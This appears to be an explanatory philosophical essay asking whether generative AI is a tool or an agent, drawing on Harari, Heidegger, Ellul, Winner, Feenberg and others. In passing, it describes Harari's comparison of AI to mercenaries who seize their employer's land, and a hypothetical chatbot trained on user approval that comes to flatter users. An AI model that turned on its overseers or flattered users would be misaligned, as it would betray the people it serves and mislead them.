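# Generative AI as tool or quasi-agent

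## What it means to call AI a tool or an agent

Generative AI is software trained on large bodies of data to produce text, images, computer code or actions on a computer. People disagree about whether it is a tool or an agent. On the instrumental view, any technology is a means to ends set by the people who use it, so a language model is a tool like the printing press or the spreadsheet. The opposing view is that these systems are agents because they select actions to achieve goals. A separate worry, relevant to both views, is that even a technology with no goals may spread until nobody can do without it.

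The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens*, has done more than most to make this a public argument. At Davos in January 2026, in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent." A person holding a knife chooses whether to cut salad or kill someone with it, but AI, he said, is a knife that makes the choice by itself. In July he came closer to a definition in an interview with Jiménez Barca for El País, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). He said that an agent makes decisions, while a tool is something its holder fully controls. He still counts nuclear energy as a tool because it does not decide whether to power a city or destroy it.

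Others think this gets agency wrong. Anoush Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, had already answered an earlier version of the claim in *AI is not an agent* (2025), arguing that agency requires intention and self-reflection and that machines lack both. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that current systems are "very general tools" and objected to language that credits them with intent.

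### Three marks of a mere tool

Harari's definition is a bit too strict about tools and too loose about agents. A chainsaw is plainly a tool, even though it can kick back and nobody has full control of it. Few people would call a lift's controller an agent, though it "decides" which floor to serve next. The ordinary idea of a mere tool can be divided into three conditions: its purposes come from the user, it acts only when someone uses it, and the user can stop using it with consequences he or she can bear.

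A hammer easily meets all three conditions. A thermostat is a less clear case. The owner picks the temperature and can switch the device off, but it keeps firing the boiler while the household sleeps. Either it acts when nobody is using it, or leaving it switched on counts as use. It seems to be a tool on both readings, since it can only turn the heating on or off and the dial setting determines when it does so. Running unattended is therefore weak evidence of agency. A better sign is how much the user's instruction leaves open and how the system fills in the rest.

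Something can pursue goals and serve another's purposes at the same time, so the contrast in Harari's slogan "agents, not tools" is too sharp. He used the phrase in London on 5 October 2026, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). A sheepdog, for example, is both an agent and an instrument. When the shepherd whistles for the flock to be penned, the dog picks its own line around the sheep and heads off the ewe that breaks away. It also has wants that no shepherd gave it, and when bored it may herd sheep that nobody asked it to herd. On almost any account the dog is an agent, but it is also an instrument of the shepherd, who bought it for a job and can retire it. Its agency does mean that it isn't a *mere* tool, and the claim worth testing is whether the same is true of AI.

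A plain chatbot has access only to the conversation. When a user asks for a recipe, it supplies one and does nothing further until the next message, so it comes closer than the thermostat to acting only when used. Most people can also close the window and get on with their day. It is less clear that the chatbot's purposes come from its user. The user makes the request, but the company behind the chatbot has trained it to adopt a certain tone and refuse certain requests, and the user had no say in that. Manufacturers shape hammers too, but they don't build them to refuse certain jobs.

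Overall, the plain chatbot is close to a mere tool, and the image of the self-directing knife fits it poorly. The image fits some newer systems much better, even though developers build them from the same kind of model.

### How a generative model becomes an AI agent

A language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Its output is the probability, for each token in its vocabulary, that the token comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a vast set of adjustable numbers.

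Training sets the model's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. In symbols, the procedure lowers the sum of −log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it) over the whole collection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of computation, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

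Post-training gives the model those habits. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers in a particular field. They also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely and penalized outputs less likely. The reward may reflect human preferences or, as is common for mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct, which a computer can often check.

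Reinforcement learning matters for the dispute over purposes because it rewards success by a standard that developers and their raters set before any user arrives, whereas pre-training rewards accurate prediction of existing text. If a model has anything like goals of its own, reinforcement learning is a natural place to look for their origin, though a tendency to produce high-scoring outputs need not be a goal in any rich sense. Developers choose the data and the rewards, but nobody writes down the resulting rules, and the weights are hard to interpret even for the developers. *More than a tool* (Vacura, 2025) treats this as a real break in the history of technology. It distinguishes five stages, from passive extensions of the body to neural networks, and argues that the partial autonomy, opacity and unpredictability of neural networks force us to rethink what an instrument is. The opacity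 of neural networks does seem new, but it is less clear that opacity counts against being a tool, since people used willow bark for pain long before anyone knew how it worked.

A trained model produces output one token at a time. The software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Many recent models produce long intermediate working, called a "chain of thought", before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this technique with large gains on hard problems in mathematics, coding and science.

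Critics call the way language models generate text glorified autocomplete. At the World Economic Forum, Harari answered by asking his listeners to watch for the next word that popped into their heads and say where it came from. They could not, so, he suggested, human thought may not be so different. His answer helps show that producing one word after another does not by itself rule out thinking, but it gives little positive reason to say that the model thinks. People are poor at observing how their own minds work, and two processes can both be opaque to introspection, or involve no inner experience at all, without being alike.

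So far the model only emits text. To get actions, engineers put it inside a program that treats some of the text as commands. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in the file that introduces a piece of software. The cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request.
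2. The model's output is either a final message or a tool call, for instance a command to print the current contents of the file.
3. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The cycle repeats until the output is a message to the user, such as a note that the diagram is in place. Control then returns to the user.

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The system's working memory is mostly the growing transcript, which the program sends back to the model at each step. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once (its context window), so when the transcript gets too long, the program replaces it with a shorter substitute. The model's weights don't change during this process, so Harari's statement that AI can "learn and change by itself" describes such a system only loosely. The system's behaviour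 can adapt a great deal to what is in the transcript, but lasting changes to the model come from further training, which the developer runs.

Engineers call the whole system an AI agent. Like the thermostat, it usually has its target set by somebody else, but like the sheepdog, it chooses the intermediate steps itself, such as which files to read, what to change, and whether to try again after an error. It keeps acting while the user is away. The user still has some control, since Codex's instructions cover which folders the system may write to and when it must ask permission to run a command. However, Bolin notes that the sandbox, which enforces such restrictions, covers only Codex's own command tool, so tools from other suppliers have to provide their own safeguards.

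Engineers call these systems agents, but Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word in computing to a 1973 paper and finds no agreed meaning at any point since. The AI company Anthropic reserves it for systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software firm LangChain applies it wherever a language model decides the control flow of an application. Bent proposes three minimum requirements: a system must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue objectives through several planned steps, and keep a representation of its surroundings that informs what it does next. A basic chatbot does not meet these requirements, but Codex, as Bolin describes it, appears to.

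But Bent calls the resulting property "agenticness" and sets aside agency in the philosopher's sense of acting intentionally and meaningfully. As Bent recounts, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one in 1995. The weak notion requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, responsiveness to the environment and initiative in pursuit of goals. The strong notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Much of the disagreement between Harari and his critics seems to be about which notion the word "agency" should refer to. But even if they agreed on the strong notion, whether anything in these systems deserves to be called a belief would remain a factual question.

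### Operational autonomy and autonomous technology

"Autonomous" is similarly ambiguous, because it can describe two different ways for a technology to stop being a mere tool. Operational autonomy is a device's ability to run and choose steps without an operator. The thesis of autonomous technology is that technology as a whole develops and spreads beyond anyone's effective choice.

A drone of the sort that Harari described to Jiménez Barca, whose software could select which of two buildings to crash into, illustrates operational autonomy. An officer might launch such a drone to destroy radar stations in a certain valley. The software compares camera images with stored patterns, and the drone flies into a building that scores as a match. The officer chose the valley and the kind of target, but no human chose that building or was at the controls when the drone hit it. The army can still decide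 not to use the drone, but the example casts doubt on whether it acts only when someone uses it and whether its purposes come from the user, as the conditions for being a tool require. The general purpose came from the officer, while the particular one came from the software.

An ordinary car is nearly the reverse case. It has almost no operational autonomy, since it goes where the driver steers and otherwise sits still. But suppose a town has grown up around driving. The supermarket has moved to the ring road, the bus company has cut its routes for lack of passengers, and most jobs are fifteen miles away. A resident who sells the car may have to give up their job as well. Each car still serves its driver's purposes and moves only when driven, so those two conditions hold, but residents can no longer freely stop using their cars.

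The example supports a weaker claim than the full thesis. Individual residents cannot give up driving, but the town council might, over a few decades, bring back the buses and let shops open in the centre. The claim that a technology escapes everyone's choice requires further argument, of the kind that the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner supplied.

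Public argument about AI tends to conflate the two ideas, as did Harari's Davos talk. His knife is an example of operational autonomy. Later in the talk, he imagined AI systems inventing financial products too complex for any human to understand. He asked whether a government would let these products into its markets or block them and cut itself off from the American financial system. That government would be in the same position as the resident with the car. It would face much the same choice if a team of human mathematicians in New York had invented the products, so the agency of AI adds little to the problem. The Nerve reported that, in the same London conversation as the slogan about agents, Harari said people are "still in control" and can remain so if they make the right decisions. He therefore holds that AI already has operational autonomy, but not that it has already passed beyond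 human choice.

### Agency, mind, intelligence and consciousness

Four more terms need separating, because an argument about one easily turns into an argument about another. Agency is the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of goals, and people disagree about whether it requires a mind. Having a mind means having real mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Intelligence is skill at solving problems and reaching goals, regardless of how the system does it. Consciousness is felt experience, which a person has when in pain and lacks under deep anaesthesia.

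At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Harari said there is "zero evidence that AIs can feel anything". He was less clear about intelligence, thinking and agency. After suggesting that thinking may amount to putting words in order, he said, "If they can think, they are agents". This doesn't follow, because a translation program puts words in order very well, which is a kind of intelligence, but has no obvious goal for which it selects its actions.

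He then compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, in the traditional story, were brought over by a British king to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves. Harari said that leaders understand that human mercenaries have a mind of their own but fail to see the same danger in AI. This comparison requires much more of AI than the one with a knife that selects what to cut, which requires only some process of selection. The mercenaries turned on their employer because they wanted land, so the comparison holds only if AI systems have desires, or if a system without desires can behave as though it had them. Some philosophers leave that choice open by using the term quasi-agent for any system whose behaviour can be interpreted as an agent's, whether or not there are mental states behind it.

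## The case that generative AI is a tool

Defenders of the instrumental view doubt that anyone needs the word "quasi-agent". They think existing ways of describing devices that do complicated work for human ends fit AI well enough.

### Technology as a means

The best-known statement of the instrumental view is in *The Question Concerning Technology*, a 1954 essay by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wanted to get beyond that view. The essay begins with two everyday definitions of technology, as a means to an end and as a human activity. He thought the definitions belong together because setting ends and finding the means to them is a human activity. They apply to modern machinery as well as to craft tools. A radar station is more complex than a weather vane, but people built both for their own purposes.

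Heidegger called this definition correct but incomplete, and later in the essay he called a *merely* instrumental definition untenable. He objected because he thought modern technology leads people to treat everything as stock to be called up on demand, not because he thought machines were acquiring minds. A dammed Rhine, for example, becomes a supplier of water power. He described the modern machine as "completely unautonomous" because it has its place only within that system of ordering. On the narrow question of whether machines are agents, he supports the tool view more than he undermines it.

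In *Critical Theory of Technology*, Andrew Feenberg describes the instrumental view, which he rejects, as the dominant outlook of modern governments. Its supporters call technology neutral, which Feenberg breaks down into four claims. A technology is not tied to any particular end. It is also not tied to a political system, so a steam turbine is as useful under socialism as under capitalism. It rests on causal truths that hold in every society, and the same standard of efficiency applies to it everywhere. On these assumptions, values can limit the use of a technology without changing what it is. A country might ban a fertility treatment on religious grounds and accept the drawbacks, but the treatment would be the same as anywhere else.

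### Whether tools are neutral

The claim that technology is indifferent to ends has drawn the most criticism. Its most explicit defender is the American philosopher Joseph Pitt, who used the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill" as the title of a paper. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Boaz Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument: if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts, but they can't, so artefacts contain values only trivially or not at all.

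Pitt's example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses and the Black passengers who would have taken them to the beach. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's point doesn't depend on it. He asks where in the drawings anyone could find the racism. The drawings specify the clearance and the depth of the roadbed, and neither number looks like a value. For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which moves that person to act.

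Miller replies that built-in values often work because people overlook them. Some cities fit benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Most passers-by never think about the bars, but an investigator can still work out their purpose. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function and those features have no other reasonable justification. If a council can plausibly say that the bars help elderly people stand up, this test doesn't settle whether the benches embody a value.

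Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, finds Miller's objections to Pitt unconvincing but still rejects neutrality. He argues that Pitt describes artefacts in purely physical terms, which leaves out their functions as well as their values. This seems a better reply than Miller's. A bridge's drawings don't show that it is for crossing the road any more than they show racism, yet people can still find out what the bridge is for. If people can identify functions, they can also identify the values that some functions carry.

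The instrumental view can give up the claim that tools are neutral without losing much. A bench with bars across it works against the person who wants to sleep on it because the council wanted it to. The purposes still come from people, though not only from the person using the tool. Similarly, a defender of the tool view can say that a chatbot refuses a request because the company trained it to, without supposing that the chatbot objects to anything.

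The comparison is weaker where training produces a tendency that nobody intended. Suppose a company rewards answers that users like and ends up with a chatbot that flatters them. An instrumentalist will call this a defect, like a car that pulls to the left, and that seems fair. Miller's point about durability applies too. Moses's bridges went on blocking buses long after public attitudes to segregation had changed, and a widely used model could likewise carry its makers' choices into situations they never considered.

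### What the word "agent" adds

Margaryan contrasts AI as a tool with AI as a competitor and AI as a collaborator. She rejects both alternatives, the second because collaboration requires parties of similar status. She lists four requirements for an agent: forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. Roughly, an agent plans ahead, means to do what it does, corrects itself along the way and can examine its own thinking.

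Margaryan asserts that current machines lack these abilities but hardly argues for it, and some items on her list look less secure than others. Codex, the programming agent, chooses a series of steps and may try something else when a command fails, which at least outwardly resembles planning and self-correction. Margaryan could answer that the resemblance is not enough without real intention, but then her whole argument depends on intention. A sheepdog probably lacks self-reflexivity, so anyone who wants to count dogs as agents needs a less demanding standard and must then explain why the machine still fails to meet it.

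Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, gives two more reasons to deny that AI systems act. Their goals come from outside, and any variation in their output comes from a random element that developers deliberately built in. The point about randomness is good, because drawing the next word at random does not amount to choosing it. The point about goals is weaker, because a conscript also gets his orders from outside and is still an agent.

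Other defenders of the tool view are mainly giving advice. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue that Aristotle's ethics offers the best framework for dealing with AI. According to the summary in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Lyceum Project*, they want people to think of AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help individuals and communities to flourish, not as beings with a moral standing comparable to that of humans. Flourishing, in their sense, centres on exercising distinctively human capabilities. On this view, a school might prefer software that questions a pupil about her essay to software that writes it for her. A company could build an artificial agent without refuting this advice, which concerns what people ought to build.

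David Holtgrave, a philosopher at the University of Halle, makes a different argument in *An Agent or a Tool?*, published in the journal *Contemporary Aesthetics*. Holtgrave grants that somebody could define a kind of agency that AI has, but asks what anyone would gain by using the definition. If a person is also involved, and treating that person as the only agent explains events at least as well, then calling the AI an agent adds nothing to the explanation. For example, when someone burns their hair trying to dry it with a toaster, the toaster's agency is a poor explanation.

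Holtgrave develops the point with a story about a painter who buys a painting robot. At first the robot's pictures come out wrong, but she gradually learns which commands produce the results she wants. Two visitors to the gallery insist that the robot made the picture. The painter says that she made it using the robot, as she might have used a brush. Holtgrave agrees with her. He thinks the visitors see a second agent only because they lack her practical knowledge.

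He answers two possible objections. Neural networks are opaque, but he argues that a photographer can master a camera without knowing the physics. The same prompt can also give different results, but he argues that someone who throws dice can intend a chance outcome without sharing the credit with the dice.

This argument works well against much loose talk about what AI "wanted to do" with a picture, but as a general test for agency it would rule out some real agents. A shepherd who has worked one dog for ten years may know exactly how it will handle a slope, and the dog is still an agent. Holtgrave allows that a labourer on a building site can be both a tool and an agent, and confines his argument to weaker, nonhuman kinds of agency, but a dog's agency is of that kind. If the robot is not an agent, the reason must be something other than the painter's skill in handling it, perhaps that it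 has no wants.

### Using a thing and handing over a job

Jon Dron, who studies learning and technology at Athabasca University in Canada, would question the painter's claim to have made the picture. In *Just a metatool?*, he defines a tool, roughly, as something an intelligent agent works with to change something else. A pen is a tool when somebody writes on paper with it. A chatbot's user, however, works on the prompt, and the system produces the text. So Dron counts the prompt as the tool and the system as the thing it acts on. He suggests the word "metatool" for a system that uses tools to do what we ask. He worries that people who call AI a tool overrate their own part in the result, because they believe they are extending their abilities when they are drawing on the machine's.

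By this objection, a dishwasher would also be more than a mere tool, because its user hands over the washing-up instead of doing it with a sponge. Dron says that a dishwasher is an appliance and not a tool, but he doesn't consider it an agent, and people generally don't either. Although nobody wields a dishwasher, it is a mere tool in the ordinary sense that its owner gives it its purpose, it runs only when someone starts it, and the household can go back to washing by hand.

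So whether generative AI is a tool depends less on the fact that users delegate to it than on what they delegate. The dishwasher's makers fixed the cycle in advance, and an owner who has read the manual knows what will happen to her plates. If she asks an AI agent to sort out her inbox, something has to determine which messages matter and whether her old school's newsletter is junk, and neither she nor the manufacturer has done so. Replying to a reader, Dron similarly says that a generative AI is like a dishwasher that decided to juggle the dishes or write a book.

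Even so, Dron denies that these systems have intentions of their own. He says a sheepdog has wants and drives, whereas generative AI acts on its users' intentions. That is plausible when a user asks it to translate a menu. In the inbox case, though, the user's intention doesn't cover the whole job, and in other cases the intention may be someone else's. Dron notes that Amazon's search promotes what Amazon would like to sell, so if the search is a tool, it is Amazon's rather than the shopper's.

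### Models as libraries

The tool view has to explain why AI-generated text makes so much sense if there is no mind behind it. The strongest recent version of the view attributes that sense to the people who wrote the training data. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models let people use information that other people have accumulated. They compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies, and call the usual talk of intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

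Shalizi (2025), a co-author of that paper, writes that ideas pass from one mind to another through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, and that a cultural technology changes how they pass. Printing did this, and he thinks language models do too. He regards them as a new form of information retrieval. If a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord about damp, on this view the good sense in the letter comes from all the tenants, lawyers and housing advisers who have written about damp before. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) restates the position and calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in calling AI a "normal technology".

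An obvious objection to the library view is that language models constantly produce new sentences, which libraries never do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the view against this objection, then raise a harder one.

Lederman and Mahowald begin their defence with the example of a photocopier. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the biographer means it to. Every printed copy inherits that reference, and so does a photocopy made by accident when a loose page blows into a faulty machine. They call the meaning the biographer produces basic and the meaning the copies inherit derivative. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning, so on the library view all the meaning in a model's output is derivative.

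To show how a new sentence could have derivative meaning, they imagine a simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever had that thought, but it still means something. Its words inherit their meaning from earlier uses, and it inherits its structure from the original sentence. If a program that prints single words at random happened to produce a sentence, that sentence would have no more meaning than letters the wind had drawn in sand.

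Language models resemble the name-swapping program, though they pick up much more than grammar. They are trained on intelligible text and produce intelligible text, and they would presumably produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald argue that because the output depends on the data in this way, even wholly new text owes its meaning to people. This is a good defence, and it doesn't require the model to have beliefs.

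### A name that nobody had used

Their harder objection, the novel reference problem, concerns names that the model itself makes up. It goes as follows:

1. If a language model is only a cultural technology, every name in its output gets its reference from people.
2. A model can coin a name and use it for something that no author in its training data ever called by that name.
3. The training data therefore can't have given the name its reference.
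4. So people supply the reference at some other point, or the name doesn't refer at all, or the model supplies the reference, for which it would need beliefs and intentions.

To illustrate, Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It produced "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be Robespierre, whom presumably no one had ever called Marion Starlight. They also describe a second test, which they did not run, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. In this case, both the names and the things they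 refer to are new. They expected models to pass this test.

The first case is a single transcript, and it is less clear than they suggest. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and was guillotined at about the same time. One could stop the conversation after the description, ask a hundred times who Marion Starlight is, and see whether the answer is always Robespierre. If the answer were sometimes Saint-Just, it would be hard to argue that the model had meant one particular man all along.

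If the names do refer, defenders of the library view have to identify people who could have given them their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates. One is the raters whose feedback shapes a model after its first stage of training. They reply that models without this feedback also write text that seems meaningful, and could probably coin names too. Another candidate is the model's makers, who might settle what its words refer to in the way a thermometer's makers settle what its digits mean. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, and the reading still stands for that temperature. In reply, they imagine two teams that build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to calculate how probable sentences are. They find it odd to say that only the chatbot's words would mean anything. Perhaps it is not so odd, since a squiggle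 that is a signature on a cheque can be just a doodle elsewhere.

The user is a more natural candidate, since they presumably intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for whichever person fitted the description. But Lederman and Mahowald ask us to imagine that a machine generating random prompts produces the same request. The name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although nobody had intended anything.

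They think the most promising candidate is the reader. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have developed a theory on which words can have meaning because of how readers would understand them. But readers would also understand a sentence that the wind had drawn in sand, even though such a sentence means nothing. A defender of the library view could instead say that most of a model's output has meaning but its invented names do not. That keeps the theory simple, but it requires denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone, when it certainly appears to.

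Lederman and Mahowald's own account of new sentences may contain a better reply. People often introduce names in writing, as when parents announce a birth or explorers label a map. If a model can pick up sentence structure from such texts, it can also pick up the practice of naming. "Marion Starlight" would then get its reference from the description around it, and every word of that description has inherited its meaning. Similarly, a booking code issued by an airline's computer refers to one passenger's reservation, although no person chose the code and the computer has no beliefs about the passenger. The airline set up its codes deliberately, whereas nobody planned for the model to name Robespierre. But the example of the page that blew into the photocopier suggests that reference can be passed on without anyone planning it.

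Lederman and Mahowald could answer that the library view is getting complicated, and that it is simpler to say the model intends "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Interpretivists hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways best explained by ascribing them, so for them the explanation's success is direct evidence of real intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretivism some credence should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which rabbits and spiders have too. The increase should probably be small, given that there is only one transcript and that naming practices offer a reply.

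Even if the library view is right, it doesn't quite make AI a mere tool. Farrell and Shalizi compare large models to markets and bureaucracies as well as to libraries. A farmer doesn't use the wheat market the way he uses his tractor, because he doesn't set the market's purposes, trading continues while he sleeps, and he would struggle to sell his crop without it. A market therefore meets none of the three conditions for being a mere tool, even though it has no mind and is not an agent.

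## The case that technology can escape control without having a mind

Jacques Ellul believed that modern technology as a whole had become like the wheat market, a mindless system that no farmer controls or can easily leave. If he was right, people can lose control of a technology even when none of its devices has a mind.

### Ellul on efficiency

Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about what he called *technique* rather than about machines. By technique he meant all the rationally developed methods, in any field, that are the most efficient of their day. Production lines, filing systems and sprinters' training plans are all examples. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) starts from a passage in which Ellul declared that technique "has become autonomous" and obeys its own laws.

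Suppose a hospital has two ways to remove a gallbladder, and its records show that patients recover faster and die less often with one of them. The surgeons then have nothing left to decide. Ellul thought more and more decisions were becoming like this one. In his view, the person who appears to choose only registers which method gave the best results, and he wrote that a machine could do the same.

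Ellul's answer to the objection that people still decide what hospitals are for, as Winner explains it, is that people take such ends for granted and put all their thought into the means. They still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, but these words no longer guide what they do, and the available means determine what the words mean. The wish to get about, for example, becomes a wish for a car, and then for everything a car needs. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, Ellul regarded technique as a system whose parts are so closely linked that a change to one affects the others. For example, a town that accepts cars can't easily refuse motorways.

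The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* rejects as unjust the common description of Ellul as a doomsayer. It reads him as asking whether people can really deliberate about the future when technical advance is beyond dispute. This reading is more modest and more plausible than the claim that technique obeys its own laws.

### How people lose control

Winner admits that the idea of technology out of control looks bizarre, and he wanted to know why so many level-headed people had held it. He argues that some ordinary assumptions had stopped working. People expect to understand what they have made, but each specialist knows only one part of a modern technical system, and everyone else is helpless when that part breaks down. People also expect their tools to do what they want and nothing more, yet weapons programmes and road networks seem to grow by their own momentum. Winner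 calls this a loss of mastery. He accepts that people still operate these systems, but argues that their relation to them is often not what they suppose.

Sometimes people drift into social changes that none of them chose. Winner's example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolts, reindeer herders in Finland, after they took up the snowmobile. They wanted it so they could herd faster, and it worked. But some herders became unemployed, which was new to their culture, or had to work for wages. Families also began to want washing machines, telephones and chain saws, and whether they could have them depended largely on how well they had adapted to the snowmobile. Each herder had a good reason to buy one, but a highly equal society became unequal almost overnight.

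Ordinary politics handles such cases badly because people organise to defend their interests only once they know what is threatening them. The herders who lost out to the snowmobile could have organised against it only after it was established. Winner also thinks people half-deliberately leave the results of new technology open. They have learned that inventions usually do more than their inventors planned, and they count on the surprises being good. A company that releases a general-purpose chatbot and waits to see what people do with it is also counting on good surprises.

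What Winner calls the technological imperative concerns what a technology needs in order to work, whereas drift concerns what follows from it. He points out that there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them. For a larger example, he quotes the historian David Landes on the Industrial Revolution, in which textile machines needed steam engines and coal, the engines needed iron, and moving all of this required railways, which needed still more iron and coal.

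In principle, the imperative is conditional. A society that wants a certain result and has chosen a certain means to it must supply whatever that means requires, but it could escape by giving up the result. Winner replies that people soon come to depend on the result for their comfort or even survival, so anyone who proposes giving it up seems mad. A country could switch off its electricity, for example, but a government that tried would soon fall. He compares having a technology to having a child, which also commits people to a long series of things they didn't foresee when they made the decision.

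### A worked example of reverse adaptation

Winner's most original idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. One of his examples is the College Entrance Examination Board's testing of American school pupils.

A school aims to educate its pupils, which includes teaching them to write a clear page of prose. Universities need to compare applicants from thousands of schools, so they rely on a standard test. Pupils answer it by marking squares on a sheet in pencil so that a computer can score it. The test can therefore measure only what pupils can show in that way in about four hours. For instance, a pupil can show that she can pick out the faulty sentence from a list of five, but not that she can write a good one.

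Pupils and teachers soon realise how much depends on the score. Many pupils in their last year of school spend most of their time practising for the test, which leaves less time for other work. Writing is an obvious thing to cut because it earns no marks. When Winner was writing, people were already seriously worried that basic writing skills were declining for this reason. An official of the testing organisation reported hearing from teachers that if the Board didn't require writing, schools wouldn't value it and teachers wouldn't ask for it.

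The schools had adopted the test to measure their success in educating pupils, but by then their working aim was high scores. Nobody involved wanted pupils to write badly, and nobody had deliberately misused the test. The computer had no view about prose, since it only counted pencil marks.

The College Board added a compulsory essay to its main test in 2005 and made it optional again in 2016. The addition counts against the idea that people were powerless, though it took them nearly thirty years. It also fits Winner's account rather well, because getting schools to teach writing meant changing the test.

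### Heidegger's stock of resources

Winner's mechanisms work through institutions such as schools and markets. Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, was concerned with how things look to people before they choose anything. He argued that modern technology makes everything, not only the dammed Rhine, appear as a stock of resources. A forest looks like timber, and eventually people look like a supply of labour. He called this way of seeing "enframing" and insisted that it is not itself technological or machine-like.

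1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) contrasts the hydroelectric plant with an old wooden bridge, which prompts people to contemplate the river's beauty. Heidegger worried most that people might lose the ability to value things this way, for example to see a forest as sacred.

Heidegger said that modern technology is "no merely human doing", by which he roughly meant that people don't choose the way of seeing that comes with it. Someone buying a chainsaw can choose between two models, but she already sees the forest as cubic metres of wood without having chosen to. In *The Turning* (1962) he went further and wrote that technology only seems to be a means in human hands, and that people have in fact been pressed into its service. On his view, trying harder to take charge doesn't help, since the will to master technology grows more urgent as technology threatens to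 slip from control. For example, a forestry service that responds to overcutting with a more exact inventory of its trees still treats them as stock to be managed.

Heidegger could therefore call the individual machine unautonomous, as he did, and still deny that people are in control. But it's hard to say what would count against his view. Many people travel a long way to see rivers because they love their beauty. Heidegger considered this objection and answered that the Rhine is then just something the holiday industry keeps on call for tour groups. He may be right about some tour groups, but we can't learn much about any particular river from a theory that explains away every counterexample so easily.

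Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, agrees with Heidegger that tools shape a way of life and that people lose sight of what they give up for them. He objects that Heidegger writes so abstractly that he can't distinguish electricity from atom bombs, or farming methods from the Holocaust. Heidegger also leaves it unclear whether enframing is an attitude or part of the design of modern devices. If it is only an attitude, people could free themselves without changing the devices, and Feenberg thinks decades of environmental politics have disproved this.

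### Feenberg's grid

The disagreements so far have been about two separate questions, whether technology is neutral between different ends and whether people control how it develops. *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (Feenberg, 2003) combines the answers to get four positions. If technology is autonomous in Feenberg's sense, people still invent it but have no real freedom to decide the next step.

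| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Determinism: Marx, modernization theorists | Instrumentalism: Pitt, everyday common sense |
| Value-laden | Substantivism: Ellul, Heidegger | Critical theory: Feenberg |

Japan in the late nineteenth century shows how the positions differ. The Meiji government imported Western technology to strengthen the country and meant to keep its traditional values, in effect assuming that instrumentalism was right. Determinists and substantivists would both expect the technology to reshape Japanese society. Determinists would usually welcome this because they think technology meets needs that all people share. Substantivists would compare importing it to converting to a new religion, because the country would be adopting efficiency and power as its values whether it meant to or not. Feenberg says it is still unclear who was right, since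 people dispute how distinctive Japan has remained.

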